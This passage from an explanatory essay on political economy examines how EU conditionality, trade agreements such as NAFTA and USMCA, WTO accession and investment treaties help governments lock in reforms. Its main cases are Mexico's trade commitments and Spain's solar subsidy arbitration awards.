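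The deadline left little chance to see whether the new rules worked. *Hungary gets EU cash* (2026), from the Brussels think tank EPC, judged that the May deal was probably necessary but failed to address the long-term restoration of the rule of law. In July the Commission still criticised Hungary's low rate of prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. If the Court adopts Ćapeta's standard that reforms must work in practice before the EU pays, some of the 2026 payments could face the same objection as those of 2023.

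A future Hungarian government could also find some of the reforms easier to undo. The July amendment reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, so that Orbán's opponents could govern without his party's consent. That change lets a later government repeal more of their laws with a simple majority, and by then the EU will have no recovery fund payments left to withhold.

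## Trade agreements as a guarantee of economic reform

Unlike the EU's recovery fund, a trade agreement rewards a government for as long as the agreement is in force, because the country's exporters keep their access to a foreign market. The reward is usually much smaller than that of EU membership, and the obligations are narrower, since most agreements cover tariffs, investment and business rules but contain little about courts or elections. Economists have nevertheless explained in some detail why a government might sign one to protect its reforms from its own later decisions.

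### Why give up the power to protect an industry?

Governments often impose tariffs because industries lobby for them. In Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's standard 1994 model, a lobby compensates the government, for example through campaign contributions, for the harm a tariff does to the rest of the economy. The government can reject any offer that is too low, so it seems to lose nothing by keeping its power over tariffs.

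Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1996), in *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures*, argued that a lobby may not compensate the government for all of the harm that protection causes. If investors expect the government to protect shoemakers, for example, they build shoe factories with money that would have produced more elsewhere. Once the factories are built, their owners bargain with the government over the tariff and compensate it for the harm from higher shoe prices. They do not pay for the capital that went into the wrong industry, because that loss happened before the bargaining began. A government that could rule out protection in advance would avoid the loss.

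This is the same problem as the flood plain, with factories in place of houses. However, a government that can extract a large share of the protected industry's profits may prefer to keep its discretion rather than commit.

Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (2005), in *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements*, extended the argument to two large countries. Each government tries to maximise aW + C, where W is national welfare, C is the lobby's contributions and a is the weight the government gives to welfare. A government with a low a cares more about contributions. If x is the share of the available capital that has gone into the protected industry, the government and the lobby settle on a tariff of

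t = (1 − x)/3 + 2x/(3a)

The first term would exist even without a lobby, because a large country can push down the price foreigners receive by taxing their goods. The second term is the lobby's influence, which grows with the amount of capital in the industry. Investors foresee this tariff and keep moving into the industry until its return, after contributions, is no higher than in other industries.

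Two countries can sign an agreement before investors can next move their capital. How far the countries cut tariffs depends on how many investors can move. If all of them can, free trade costs them nothing, since they can earn the normal return elsewhere, and they will not pay to prevent it. If none can, they will resist it, and the agreement cannot correct the misplaced investment anyway.

The table applies the model's formulas to invented values (a demand parameter of 1.75 and two values of *a*). Tariffs are given as a percentage of the free-trade price.

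| Weight on welfare (a) | Tariff without an agreement | Agreed tariff if capital cannot move | Agreed tariff if capital moves freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 28% | 0% |

A government that cares more about contributions cuts tariffs less when capital cannot move, but more when capital moves freely, because it had more lobbying to escape from. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare therefore expect agreements to liberalise trade most in industries that capital can easily leave. They note that land cannot move and that governments have liberalised agriculture very little, but they offer this as a casual observation rather than a test.

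In a fuller version of the model, an immediate tariff cut ends the two countries' attempts to exploit each other. Tariffs then fall gradually because owners who cannot yet move their capital will pay to keep some protection for the next few years, but not for the distant future, when they expect to have moved it.

The model may also explain why trade agreements usually set tariff ceilings, which let a country charge less than the agreed rate but not more. If an agreement fixed the exact tariff, the treaty would guarantee the industry's protection, and the industry would have no need to pay the government for it. Under a ceiling, the government can threaten to lower the tariff, so the industry must keep making contributions to prevent this. Those contributions reduce the industry's profits and discourage the excess investment that caused the problem. In the model, ceilings are never worse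 than exact tariffs, but they are better only when some capital can move and some cannot, and when contributions matter enough to the government.

The evidence on tariff ceilings is mixed. The model predicts that countries will charge the maximum tariff allowed. Rich countries do so for about 85% of their non-agricultural products, but developing countries do so for only 35%. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare accept that other factors, such as uncertainty about future political pressure, probably matter too.

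The model also assumes perfect enforcement, which is a more serious limitation. In the rule for reversals, this means that p is one and S is large enough to deter any breach. The model can therefore explain why a government would want an outside commitment, but it cannot predict whether the commitment will hold.

In *Do GATT Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?* (1999), Robert Staiger and Guido Tabellini looked for signs of commitment in American trade policy. In the 1970s Tokyo Round of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, the United States agreed to general tariff cuts and chose which products to exempt. Under an "escape clause", it could later protect an industry that imports had injured. A government that can commit should consider how a tariff will distort production, whereas one that decides after companies have invested will tend to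 ignore this. Staiger and Tabellini found that the United States behaved as if it considered these distortions in the Tokyo Round but ignored them in escape-clause cases. They concluded that GATT rules had helped it to commit. The comparison is clever but indirect, because the industries that seek emergency protection and the officials who handle their cases differ from those in a general negotiation.

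### Why Mexico wanted NAFTA

Mexico is the best-known case of a government using a trade agreement to secure reforms it had already made. At the end of 1982, during a debt crisis, every import needed a government permit. President Miguel de la Madrid began to open the economy in 1985 and took Mexico into the GATT. The share of manufacturing output protected by permits fell from 92% in June 1985 to 11% by 1990. The average tariff on manufactured goods fell from 34% to 14% over the same period.

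Carlos Salinas, who became president in 1988, went further. His government sold the telephone monopoly, the banks and most state-owned manufacturers, lifted a 49% limit on foreign ownership in several sectors, and changed the constitution's rules on farmland. He spent the last part of his term pursuing the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with the United States and Canada, which took effect on 1 January 1994.

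Salinas had little to gain from NAFTA by the usual measures. In 1993 the average American tariff was about 4%, and most economic models predicted that the treaty would raise Mexico's national income by 1% to 3%, or by 5% to 8% if it attracted foreign capital. Tornell and Esquivel (1997) argue in *The Political Economy of Mexico's Entry into NAFTA* that even 8% would not explain the political sacrifices Salinas accepted, and that he wanted the treaty mainly as a commitment.

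Their argument rests on the reforms Salinas had postponed. He had left most of agriculture and services protected because his party, the PRI, depended on rural votes. In the 1988 election he won 77% of the vote in the most rural areas and 34% in the most urban. Opening agriculture would weaken the local bosses who handed out farm subsidies and delivered those votes. A later president might therefore delay indefinitely, or a new party might take power and reverse his reforms. NAFTA set the timetable by treaty instead. It abolished tariffs on about half of all product categories at once and on most of the rest within five years, but allowed 10 to 15 years for those on maize and beans. This is close to the pattern Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's model predicts for an industry whose capital is hard to move.

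NAFTA was also meant to strengthen the groups that would defend it. Foreign direct investment in Mexico reached about $8 billion in 1994, more than twice the average for 1987 to 1992. When Mexico ran short of dollars at the end of that year, American companies with investments there pressed the US government to help, and within weeks Mexico had about $50 billion in credit lines and guarantees.

Tornell and Esquivel infer Salinas's motive from what he was willing to give up, so other explanations are possible. Mexico also wanted protection against American trade disputes, and in early 1990 Salinas had failed to interest European investors, who were focused on Eastern Europe. But Jaime Zabludovsky, one of Mexico's senior negotiators, and Fernando Salas later argued that NAFTA's main benefit for the country had been a stronger commitment to open trade and investment.

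The crisis was an early test of NAFTA. When Mexico ran short of dollars in 1982, it closed its borders to imports. In 1995 it raised tariffs to as much as 35% on about 500 products, but only for countries with which it had no trade agreement, and it kept cutting tariffs on American and Canadian goods on schedule. President Ernesto Zedillo favoured open markets, so the pressure for reversal was probably weaker than in 1982. But his beliefs cannot explain why he treated the two groups of countries differently. NAFTA can, because it ruled out the increase, whereas Mexico's WTO ceilings were high enough to permit it.

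### What the treaties could not protect in Mexico

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Mexico's president by then was Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who had taken office in December 2018 and blamed the market reforms since the 1980s for poverty and corruption. Yet he accepted the new agreement and kept trade with the United States open, so Mexico's commitment on tariffs held under a government with a very different outlook.

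The agreement also changed Mexican policy in some disputes. In February 2023 López Obrador banned genetically modified maize for tortillas and dough. The United States asked for an arbitration panel that August, the panel ruled against Mexico in December 2024, and Mexico dropped the restrictions within two months. A separate procedure for labour rights can work faster, because it lets the United States withdraw tariff benefits from a single factory. The United States first used it in May 2021, over a flawed union vote at a General Motors plant in Silao, and by the following February the workers had elected an independent union. In that case the agreement supported a 2019 Mexican reform that gave workers a secret ballot on their unions and contracts.

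Energy was different because NAFTA had let Mexico keep oil and most of its electricity industry in state hands. Mexico opened both to private companies only in December 2013, through a constitutional amendment under President Enrique Peña Nieto. López Obrador wanted to restore the dominance of the state companies. In March 2021 he signed a law that made the grid take power from the state utility ahead of cheaper private wind and solar power, but Mexican judges suspended it. In April 2022 his constitutional amendment on electricity failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the lower house.

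The United States and Canada complained under USMCA in July 2022 that Mexico was favouring its state companies over American and Canadian companies. Their complaint started formal consultations, and either country could have asked for a panel after 75 days. Neither did, probably in part because the United States wanted Mexico's help in controlling migration. Mexico could also cite a chapter of the agreement that recognises its right to change its constitution and laws on oil and gas, although elsewhere in the agreement it had promised foreign investors equal treatment.

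The June 2024 election removed the domestic obstacles. López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies won a two-thirds majority in the lower house and fell a few seats short of one in the Senate. In October, under his successor Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico amended the constitution to give the state utility priority, and a 2025 law reserved at least 54% of electricity generation for it. Another amendment, in December 2024, abolished the independent energy regulators and the competition authority. In the rule for reversals, S might have been large, but two years of unfinished consultations had given Mexico good reason to think that p was low.

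The courts had even less protection. An amendment of September 2024 required Mexico to choose all its judges by popular vote, which meant dismissing thousands of sitting judges. In June 2025, with turnout of about 13%, voters filled all nine seats on the Supreme Court, three of them with sitting justices, and roughly half of the other federal judgeships. USMCA requires each country to have impartial tribunals that can review official decisions on matters the agreement covers, but it does not specify how countries should choose judges. The American ambassador warned in August 2024 that the change threatened the trade relationship, and López Obrador responded by "pausing" relations with the embassy. The peso lost roughly 15% of its value between the June 2024 election and that September. Investors were nervous about the courts, but traders worldwide were also abandoning bets on the peso that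 summer for other reasons.

The two reversals were connected because the judges who had blocked the 2021 electricity law belonged to the judiciary that Morena then replaced. Tornell and Esquivel had expected exporters and foreign investors to defend the reforms by financing friendly politicians and, if necessary, the opposition. Mexican business groups opposed both changes but could not stop a party with a majority large enough to amend the constitution. In some cases, investors kept a right to compensation under investment treaty law.

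### What joining the WTO did for growth

Mexico is only one case, and its government might have kept tariffs low without a treaty. Tang and Wei offer broader evidence, using yearly data from 1981 to 2003 on developing countries outside OPEC. For each country that joined the GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001, they compared the change in growth around accession with the change in developing countries that did not join in that period.

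In the year before accession, the joining countries were growing about 2.4 percentage points faster than they had before, relative to the comparison group, and growth stayed high over the next four years. The gain came entirely from the countries that had gone through hard negotiations. Former colonies that had joined by the easy route were growing only 0.8 points faster two years after accession, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third year, investment as a share of national income had risen by about 18% in the countries with demanding terms, compared with 3% in the others.

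Besides comparing the two routes and separating the date of application from the date of entry, Tang and Wei checked for selection with a two-step method devised by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated how likely each country was to be a member, given its income, trade, limits on executive power and political closeness to the United States. They then added a term to the growth equation for whatever else had influenced membership. This term should have been statistically significant if hidden enthusiasm for reform were driving the results, but it was not, and the effect of accession remained.

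That is reassuring, but a test on a few dozen countries can easily miss a real bias. The method also relies partly on assumptions about how the unobserved influences are distributed, the same weakness Simmons and Hopkins criticised in von Stein's work on the IMF. The main growth sample did not fit these assumptions, so Tang and Wei repeated the test on a smaller sample that did and got similar results.

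Tang and Wei found that badly governed countries benefited more, using a count of the commitments that 15 countries made when they joined the WTO after 1995. The median country made 27, and China made 147. More commitments were associated with larger gains in growth where regulation and the rule of law were weak. But the groups are small, with only five of the countries having both poor governance and many commitments.

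Tang and Wei estimate that accession on demanding terms left an economy about 20% larger after five years. An effect this large probably reflects the reforms themselves as well as the promise not to undo them, and the study cannot separate the two. The former communist countries were also signing agreements with the EU in those years, but other countries that joined on demanding terms grew faster in the first two years after accession, which suggests that the EU agreements do not explain the whole effect.

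In 2004, the United States enforced one of China's commitments by complaining that China was giving tax rebates to domestic chipmakers, contrary to its terms of accession. China agreed to stop. Such cases have since become harder to finish. The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often avoid a binding result by appealing. Tang and Wei's figures predate this change, when applicants could expect a functioning court to uphold the rules.

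### Using an agreement to pass contested reforms

A trade agreement can also help a leader pass a reform in the first place. Leonardo Baccini and Johannes Urpelainen made this argument in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Economic Reform* (2014), a study of developing countries' agreements with the United States and the EU. A leader who wants to liberalise may face opponents strong enough to block each measure separately. Putting the measures into a treaty makes it more believable that they will last. It also gives exporters a reason to support them, because rejecting the reforms would mean losing access to a rich market. Baccini and Urpelainen found that countries that signed such agreements carried out more liberal reforms.

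Selection is a problem here too, since leaders who sign these agreements usually want the reforms. But in this account, that wish is part of the explanation. The agreement matters because it lets leaders win a domestic fight they might otherwise have lost, much as Guido Carli hoped the Maastricht Treaty would in Italy.

Peru shows how a government can abuse this advantage. In December 2007 its congress gave President Alan García powers to adapt Peruvian law to a trade agreement with the United States. He used them to issue about 100 decrees. Some made it easier to open indigenous land and forest in the Amazon to companies, and went well beyond what the agreement required. Protesters blocked roads, and more than 30 people died in clashes near the town of Bagua in June 2009. Congress repealed two of the decrees within two weeks. The trade agreement remained in force, but it did not protect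 reforms that the government had tied to it without persuading the people they affected.

### When the stronger partner writes the terms

The country on the other side of an agreement has its own interests. Tang and Wei cite *Behind the Scenes at the WTO*, in which Fatoumata Jawara and Aileen Kwa describe powerful members pressing developing countries to accept terms they deeply disagreed with. An existing member can even negotiate with an applicant and then refuse to apply WTO rules to it, as the United States did with Georgia, Mongolia and the Kyrgyz Republic. The threat of refusal helps the member extract more concessions.

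Mexico's dispute over maize can be read in this light. American farmers supply most of Mexico's maize imports. The panel held that Mexico had not based its restrictions on a proper assessment of the risks. The ruling was probably partly a check on disguised protection and partly a case of a trade treaty overriding a cautious national safeguard. The agreement did not distinguish between policies that Mexicans had good reason to keep and policies that they did not.

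Growth figures cannot settle this objection. Tang and Wei's results suggest that WTO terms helped the average country that negotiated them, but some of these countries might have done better with different policies. The figures also don't measure what voters lost by being unable to choose.

### When the stronger partner breaks the agreement

Salinas could use NAFTA to bind his successors because he expected the United States to honour the agreement. Since 2025 the United States has repeatedly imposed tariffs on Mexico and Canada. In spring 2025 President Donald Trump, citing migration and drugs, put a 25% tariff on Mexican goods that did not meet USMCA's rules of origin. He also imposed tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars.

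Canada received harsher treatment in 2026. In July Trump announced tariffs of 50% on Canadian goods ranging from wine to cement. He used a 1930 law that targets countries that discriminate against American products (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Imposes New 50% Tariffs on $20 Billion Worth of Canadian Products* (2026)). The tariffs applied even to goods that USMCA covers (Global News' *Trump hits Canada with new 50% tariff over ‘discriminatory’ trade actions* (2026)). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said they were "in violation" of the agreement (CTV News' *Provinces agree to cut barrier on direct-to-consumer alcohol sales* (2026)). The tariffs took effect on 22 August on about $20 billion of goods, and Canada promised to retaliate (Associated Press' *US imposes 50% tariffs on $20 billion worth of Canadian products* (2026)).

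Retaliation is the main penalty in a trade agreement, and it works badly against a much larger economy. NOTUS's *Trump 2.0 Won’t Renew Key Trade Deal Trump 1.0 Negotiated* reports that an American official held Canada's earlier retaliation against the country and praised Mexico as more cooperative. If the stronger country punishes its partners for enforcing the agreement, they have less reason to enforce it, and the agreement ends up binding only the weaker side.

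USMCA also gave the United States a legal way to weaken it. The agreement runs for 16 years, to 2036, and the three governments had to review it on 1 July 2026. If all had agreed, it would have continued for another 16 years. Mexico and Canada wanted this, and for a time they had expected the review to be largely procedural, according to CSIS's *USMCA Review 2026*. But in 2025 the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the clause existed in case Washington "needed to revise it, review it or exit it", according to The Deep Dive's *Trump Administration Threatens Withdrawal from North American Trade Pact* (2025).

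On the day of the review, the United States refused to renew the agreement, citing its "shortcomings" and U.S. trade deficits (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement remains in force, and the three countries must now review it every year until they extend it or it expires. In October Sheinbaum said talks were continuing without a result, while Trump repeatedly suggested scrapping or replacing the deal (Xinhua, *Trade deal with U.S., Canada still in effect*, 2026). It was still unrenewed in early November (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026).

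Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026) reports that Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, had told businesses before the review that their worst case was ten more years of the agreement. This was too optimistic, because any member can leave with six months' notice. Even ten years is short for a car factory that will take several years to build. Victor Herrera, chief economist at the Mexican finance executives' association, predicted that investment "will not pick up until that renewal is final", according to Gugarats (2026). If he is right, Mexico is losing some of the long-term confidence in the rules that Salinas wanted a treaty to give investors.

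The USMCA still has considerable value for Mexico. Chatham House's *US refusal to renew USMCA trade deal brings uncertainty for Mexico* (2026) calculates that about 88% of Mexican exports to the United States enter duty-free. The average tariff on all Mexican exports to the United States is about 3.4%, compared with 8.4% for India, 10.6% for Brazil and 22% for China. The United States buys roughly 80% of Mexico's exports, so a Mexican government has a strong reason not to give Washington an excuse to leave the agreement.

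That fear may no longer protect the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. Salinas tied Mexico to a text that set out future presidents' obligations. A yearly review ties the country more closely to whatever the American government wants that year, and at present Washington wants less trade with China. In December 2025 Mexico's congress approved tariffs of up to 50% on more than 1,400 products from countries without a trade agreement, most of them in Asia. Sheinbaum said the tariffs were meant to support Mexican industry, but many observers thought they were meant to please Washington before the review. If they were right, the agreement meant to keep Mexico's economy open had given the country a reason to restrict some of its trade.

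## Investment treaties and compensation for policy reversal

Under an investment treaty, a foreign company can claim compensation before an international tribunal if it loses money when a state breaks its promises. This process is called investor-state arbitration. Under a trade agreement, another government has to decide to punish the state, and it may prefer not to. The United States and Canada, for example, complained about Mexico's electricity law but took the matter no further. Pairs of countries have negotiated more than 3,000 investment treaties, and trade agreements such as NAFTA have contained similar terms.

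### How a broken promise becomes a debt

Once a company has built a power station it cannot move it, so a government that attracted the company with good terms can then raise its taxes or cut the price of its electricity. Economists call this form of the flood plain problem the obsolescing bargain. An investment treaty is meant to reassure the company before it builds, as Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2020) explain in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*

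In a typical investment treaty, each state promises not to expropriate the other's investors without compensation, not to discriminate against them, and to give them "fair and equitable treatment". Investors rely heavily on that last, vague phrase when a state changes its policy. Tribunals have often read it as protecting "legitimate expectations", roughly what an investor could reasonably count on given the law and the state's assurances when it invested. States may still change their laws, so disputes are usually about how far and how abruptly they did so.

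In many treaties, each state consents to arbitration in advance, so an investor can bring a claim without its own government's support. Typically each side picks one arbitrator and a third presides. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank. If the state refuses to take part, the tribunal can decide without it. A tribunal that finds a breach normally orders the state to pay damages and leaves the new law in force.

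States often refuse to pay awards. The convention that created ICSID therefore obliges each member state to enforce the monetary part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, according to Howard Kennedy's *The UK Supreme Court clarifies state immunity in ICSID award enforcement*. The investor can go to court in Washington or Sydney and then look for commercial assets the debtor state owns there, since embassies and other property with a public function are generally immune from seizure.

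In the rule for reversals, the award is the penalty, S, and p should be high because the investor who decides whether to pursue the penalty also receives the money. A company that hopes to do more business in a country may not want to fight its government for a decade, but it can sell its award to a fund that doesn't have this concern. But cases take years, and only foreign investors can bring them. If a government abolishes a press regulator or a clean air rule, most of the people who lose are its own citizens, who have no claim.

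### Do investors respond to the treaties?

A treaty that reassured investors should bring in more foreign investment, but early studies disagreed widely about whether this happens. One found that developing countries that signed many treaties could nearly double their share of foreign investment. Another found that a treaty with the United States brought in an extra $1 billion of investment a year. Others found little or no effect.

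Yackee (2008), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of (International) Law*, suspected that researchers were grouping strong treaties with weak ones. Some treaties contain no real right to arbitration, so an investor cannot enforce them. Yackee coded nearly 1,000 treaties involving the 18 largest sources of foreign investment and separated out those that guaranteed arbitration. Under the theory of credible commitment, these treaties should have attracted the most investment, but Yackee found no clear link between the two.

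Several things could explain this. Managers may not know about the treaties. In a small 1976 survey of business executives, 16% were familiar with ICSID and 4% thought it offered adequate protection. Governments that want more investment already have a reason to treat existing investors well, because investors talk to one another. Companies with risky projects, such as mines, can write arbitration into their own contracts. Well-publicised awards have surely made company lawyers more aware of the treaties since that survey, but the arguments about reputation and contracts still apply.

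Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies covering 1970 to 2017. Because the studies measured investment in different ways, the three researchers converted every estimate to a common measure of the correlation between treaties and investment. After they adjusted for differences between the studies and for possible bias, the effect was so small that they treat it as zero. They also found signs that researchers and journals favour positive results. Christian Bellak had earlier pooled 40 studies and reached a similar conclusion. His average estimates implied that a treaty raised investment by 4% to 13%, but after correction for publication bias the figure for yearly flows was 2.3%.

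Brada and colleagues allow that treaties may increase foreign investment by an amount current methods are too weak to detect. Official figures on foreign investment leave out what a company borrows locally. They also record the last country the money passed through, which may be where the company set up a subsidiary to qualify for a treaty. Most studies record only whether a treaty exists, not its terms. A modest effect for some countries therefore remains possible, and investment from rich countries does seem to respond more. But treaties seem unlikely to bring the average signatory large amounts of investment.

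This contrasts with Tang and Wei's finding that investment rose after countries joined the WTO on demanding terms. One likely reason is that those countries had to change their laws before joining. An investment treaty requires little reform when a country signs it, and mostly sets out what happens if the country later treats an investor badly.

### Does the threat of claims deter regulation?

Critics of investment treaties say that governments abandon or weaken good rules because they fear being sued, an effect known as regulatory chill. Defenders of the treaties rely on the same deterrent effect. A government too afraid of a claim to ban a pollutant would also be too afraid to cancel its predecessor's market reforms, and a treaty that did not deter governments would not protect those reforms.

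Investment claims have deterred governments in individual cases. In 2009 the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €1.4 billion from Germany over the water-protection conditions that Hamburg had attached to a coal power station. The parties settled, and the city relaxed the conditions. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Australia, which had just required plain cigarette packets. New Zealand wanted the same rule, but its government announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Australia kept its law, and a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim in December 2015. New Zealand passed its own law the following year.

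Studies that look beyond famous cases have mixed results. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed officials in Ontario for a 2016 article and found that ministries had changed how they vet new proposals to take account of trade and investment claims. Carolina Moehlecke (2020) found that disputes over tobacco rules could make other governments slower to adopt similar rules, although she described the challenge to state sovereignty as limited. Christine Côté, however, found no clear evidence of a chilling effect on Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation in her 2014 doctoral thesis.

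The two Canadian findings can be reconciled because vetting may change the wording or timing of a few proposals without changing how much a government regulates overall, and a rule that officials drop early never appears in the statistics. Vetting can also remove bad proposals, such as a health rule designed to keep out foreign competitors. The evidence suggests that claims sometimes delay or soften a particular measure while a dispute is pending or likely, but it does not show that they stop a government that has a strong reason to act, as Spain did.

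### Spain's promise to solar investors

In 2007 Spain offered generous support to companies that produced renewable electricity. Producers could choose either a fixed price per unit that rose every year with inflation, or the market price plus a premium. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) explains that Spain designed the scheme to give solar thermal plants a return of up to 8% under the fixed price and between 7% and 11% under the premium. Electricity consumers paid for the scheme through network charges.

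This offer attracted large-scale investment. Antin, a European infrastructure investor, later put money into two of the plants, Andasol 1 and 2 near Granada, which had opened in 2008 and 2009. But Spanish governments also kept consumers' electricity prices below the cost of supply. By 2013, during a severe recession, the accumulated shortfall had become a debt of more than €25 billion.

The Socialist government that had made the promise began the cuts in 2010 by limiting the number of hours for which solar plants could claim support. The conservative government of Mariano Rajoy then imposed a 7% tax on generators' revenue, ended support for electricity that solar plants made with natural gas, and replaced the inflation adjustment with a lower one. In July 2013 it abolished the 2007 scheme. Existing plants would instead receive what the state estimated a standard plant needed to earn about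 7.4% a year before tax over its lifetime, and the government could revise the terms every six years.

The 7.4% return was less generous than it appears. The calculation counted what a plant had already earned, so good early years reduced later support, and it used the costs of a standard plant even if the real one had cost more. Investors called this retroactive. The government replied that it had to close the deficit and hold down consumers' bills.

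The first cuts illustrate time inconsistency, since the same prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, offered the support when Spain wanted solar plants and reduced it once they were built. Spanish law gave investors little protection. Those who sued in national courts over the reforms of 2010 to 2014 lost virtually every case, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025), in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Tens of thousands of Spanish households that had put savings into solar panels had nowhere else to bring a claim, but foreign investors did because Spain belonged to the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments.

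### What the tribunals awarded

By March 2025 foreign investors had brought 51 claims against Spain for a total of €10.6 billion, according to *La Comisión Europea rechaza que España abone a Antin la compensación* (2025), a press release from Spain's energy ministry, MITECO. Tribunals had decided 43 of them. Spain had won ten outright, and three awards against it had been annulled. Awards totalled €1.5 billion, or 14% of the amount claimed, though the amount claimed included eight undecided cases.

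Investors challenged the same reforms but could not easily predict how their cases would end. UNCTAD's *Spain*, a United Nations list of the cases, includes almost every possible outcome.

| Investor | Claimed (€m) | Awarded (€m) | Tribunal's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordoba Beheer (Netherlands) | 6.9 | 6.8 | Spain broke the treaty |
| EDF (France) | 52.8 | 29.6 | Spain broke the treaty |
| Mitsui (Japan) | 199 | 31.5 | Decided for the investor |
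| Portigon (Germany) | 122.8 | 0 | Spain broke the treaty but owed no damages |
| FREIF Eurowind (UK) | 99.4 | 0 | Spain did not break the treaty |
| Sapec (Belgium) | 27.4 | 0 | The tribunal had no power to hear the case |

A final ICSID award can still be annulled and the dispute heard again. One ICSID committee annulled a €128 million award against Spain because an arbitrator appeared biased. The investors resubmitted their claim, and in October 2025 a divided tribunal awarded them €262 million, according to Mealey's *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission* (2025).

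Spain has paid very little of the compensation awarded to investors. The ministry wrote in March 2025 that it had paid nothing on any award. That June, Spain paid €32 million, including interest, on an award that the Japanese engineering company JGC had won in 2021 (Chambers, *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, 2025). By December 2025, Spain owed 27 investors about €1.75 billion in compensation, €300 million in interest and €240 million in legal costs, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*. El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) gave the same total, roughly €2.3 billion, in September 2026.

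### Why the threat of claims did not stop the cuts

The treaty required Spain to compensate foreign investors for the policy reversal, but it did not prevent the reversal. When Rajoy's government announced its July 2013 reform, it expected electricity companies to lose about €2.7 billion a year. At the end of 2025, the total Spain owed on the awards, including interest and costs, was less than one year of those expected losses. The comparison is rough, because the €2.7 billion includes losses to network companies and Spanish owners who could not use the treaty. But the government also gained from cutting their income, and the treaty required compensation only for what it took from foreigners.

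The claims also came too late to influence the ministers who made the cuts. Spain lost its first case over the reforms in 2017, four years after it abolished the 2007 scheme, and did not pay an award until 2025, when another party had been in office for seven years. Interest compensates investors for such delays, at least on paper, but it does not give ministers a reason to care about compensation that a rival government will have to pay.

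Arbitration claims may still have had some effect. We do not know whether Spain would have cut deeper without the treaty. In 2019 a new Socialist government offered older plants the 7.4% return until 2031, and required investors to drop any arbitration claims in exchange. Three claimants accepted. The concession was modest, since it kept the reduced return of 2013 and did not restore the promise of 2007.

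The reform's effect on Spain's reputation (L in the rule) also seems to have been temporary. Companies built few new solar plants in the mid-2010s, but Spain had stopped offering subsidies to new plants in 2012, so distrust was only one possible reason. Construction boomed again from about 2019, once solar power had become cheap enough to need little support.

### When EU law forbids what the treaty requires

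Spain's second defence was that EU law prevented it from paying. In *Achmea* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU members may not send disputes with each other's investors to private tribunals under bilateral treaties, because disputes that may involve EU law must stay within the EU's court system. The court extended this ruling to the Energy Charter Treaty in *Komstroy* (2021). Most of the tribunals hearing claims against Spain disagreed, reasoning that Spain had consented to arbitration in an international treaty that EU judges could not rewrite. A tribunal in Stockholm accepted Spain's argument in 2022, and MITECO's *España gana dos laudos de energías renovables por falta de jurisdicción* (2024) reports that two ICSID tribunals became the first at that institution to do so in October 2024.

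EU rules on state aid created a further obstacle. A member state needs the Commission's approval before it subsidises companies, and Spain had never sought it for the 2007 scheme. In 2018 a tribunal ordered Spain to pay Antin compensation for the lost subsidies, later corrected to €101 million. In March 2025 the Commission decided that this compensation was itself illegal state aid. It told Spain not to pay and to ensure that nobody else carried out the award, as EU Law Live's *Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation* explains. The order also covers anyone who buys the award from Antin.

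Spain therefore had two conflicting outside obligations, one to pay compensation and one not to. Romania had already faced the same conflict. It had offered tax incentives to investors in poor regions, but withdrew most of them in 2005 because the EU required it to do so before accession. Two Swedish investors, the brothers Ioan and Viorel Micula, won compensation for the withdrawal in 2013 under a treaty between Sweden and Romania, and in 2015 the Commission forbade Romania to pay it.

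A conflict like this helps a government that wants to reverse a reform, because it can choose which obligation to meet and describe its breach of the other as compliance. In the rule for reversals, EU law reduced p for claims by European investors. JGC was Japanese, so the EU objection did not apply to it, which probably helps explain why Spain paid its award first. Even so, Spain paid only after an American court had ruled against it, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the creditor's law firm. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports that in September 2026 a judge in Washington had to order Spain to pay more than €106 million on an award won by Eurus, another Japanese company.

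### Collecting the money abroad

Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the creditors. Australia's High Court recognised the Antin award in 2023, and a lower Australian court later ordered Spain to pay over €469 million under four other awards. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Spain could not use state immunity to block such cases at the outset. Spain had argued that the treaty's arbitration clause did not cover disputes between EU members. Troutman's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026) explains that the court treated this as a dispute about the scope of an existing arbitration agreement, which a judge could consider later. The US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal on 29 June 2026.

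An American court has also enforced the Antin award, which the Commission forbade Spain to pay, and three others, according to the law firm Freshfields. Four more judgments in October brought the number of American judgments against Spain to 13 (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026)). They raised the debt that creditors can now try to collect to about €935 million (Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026)). Spain is still contesting enforcement in the American courts.

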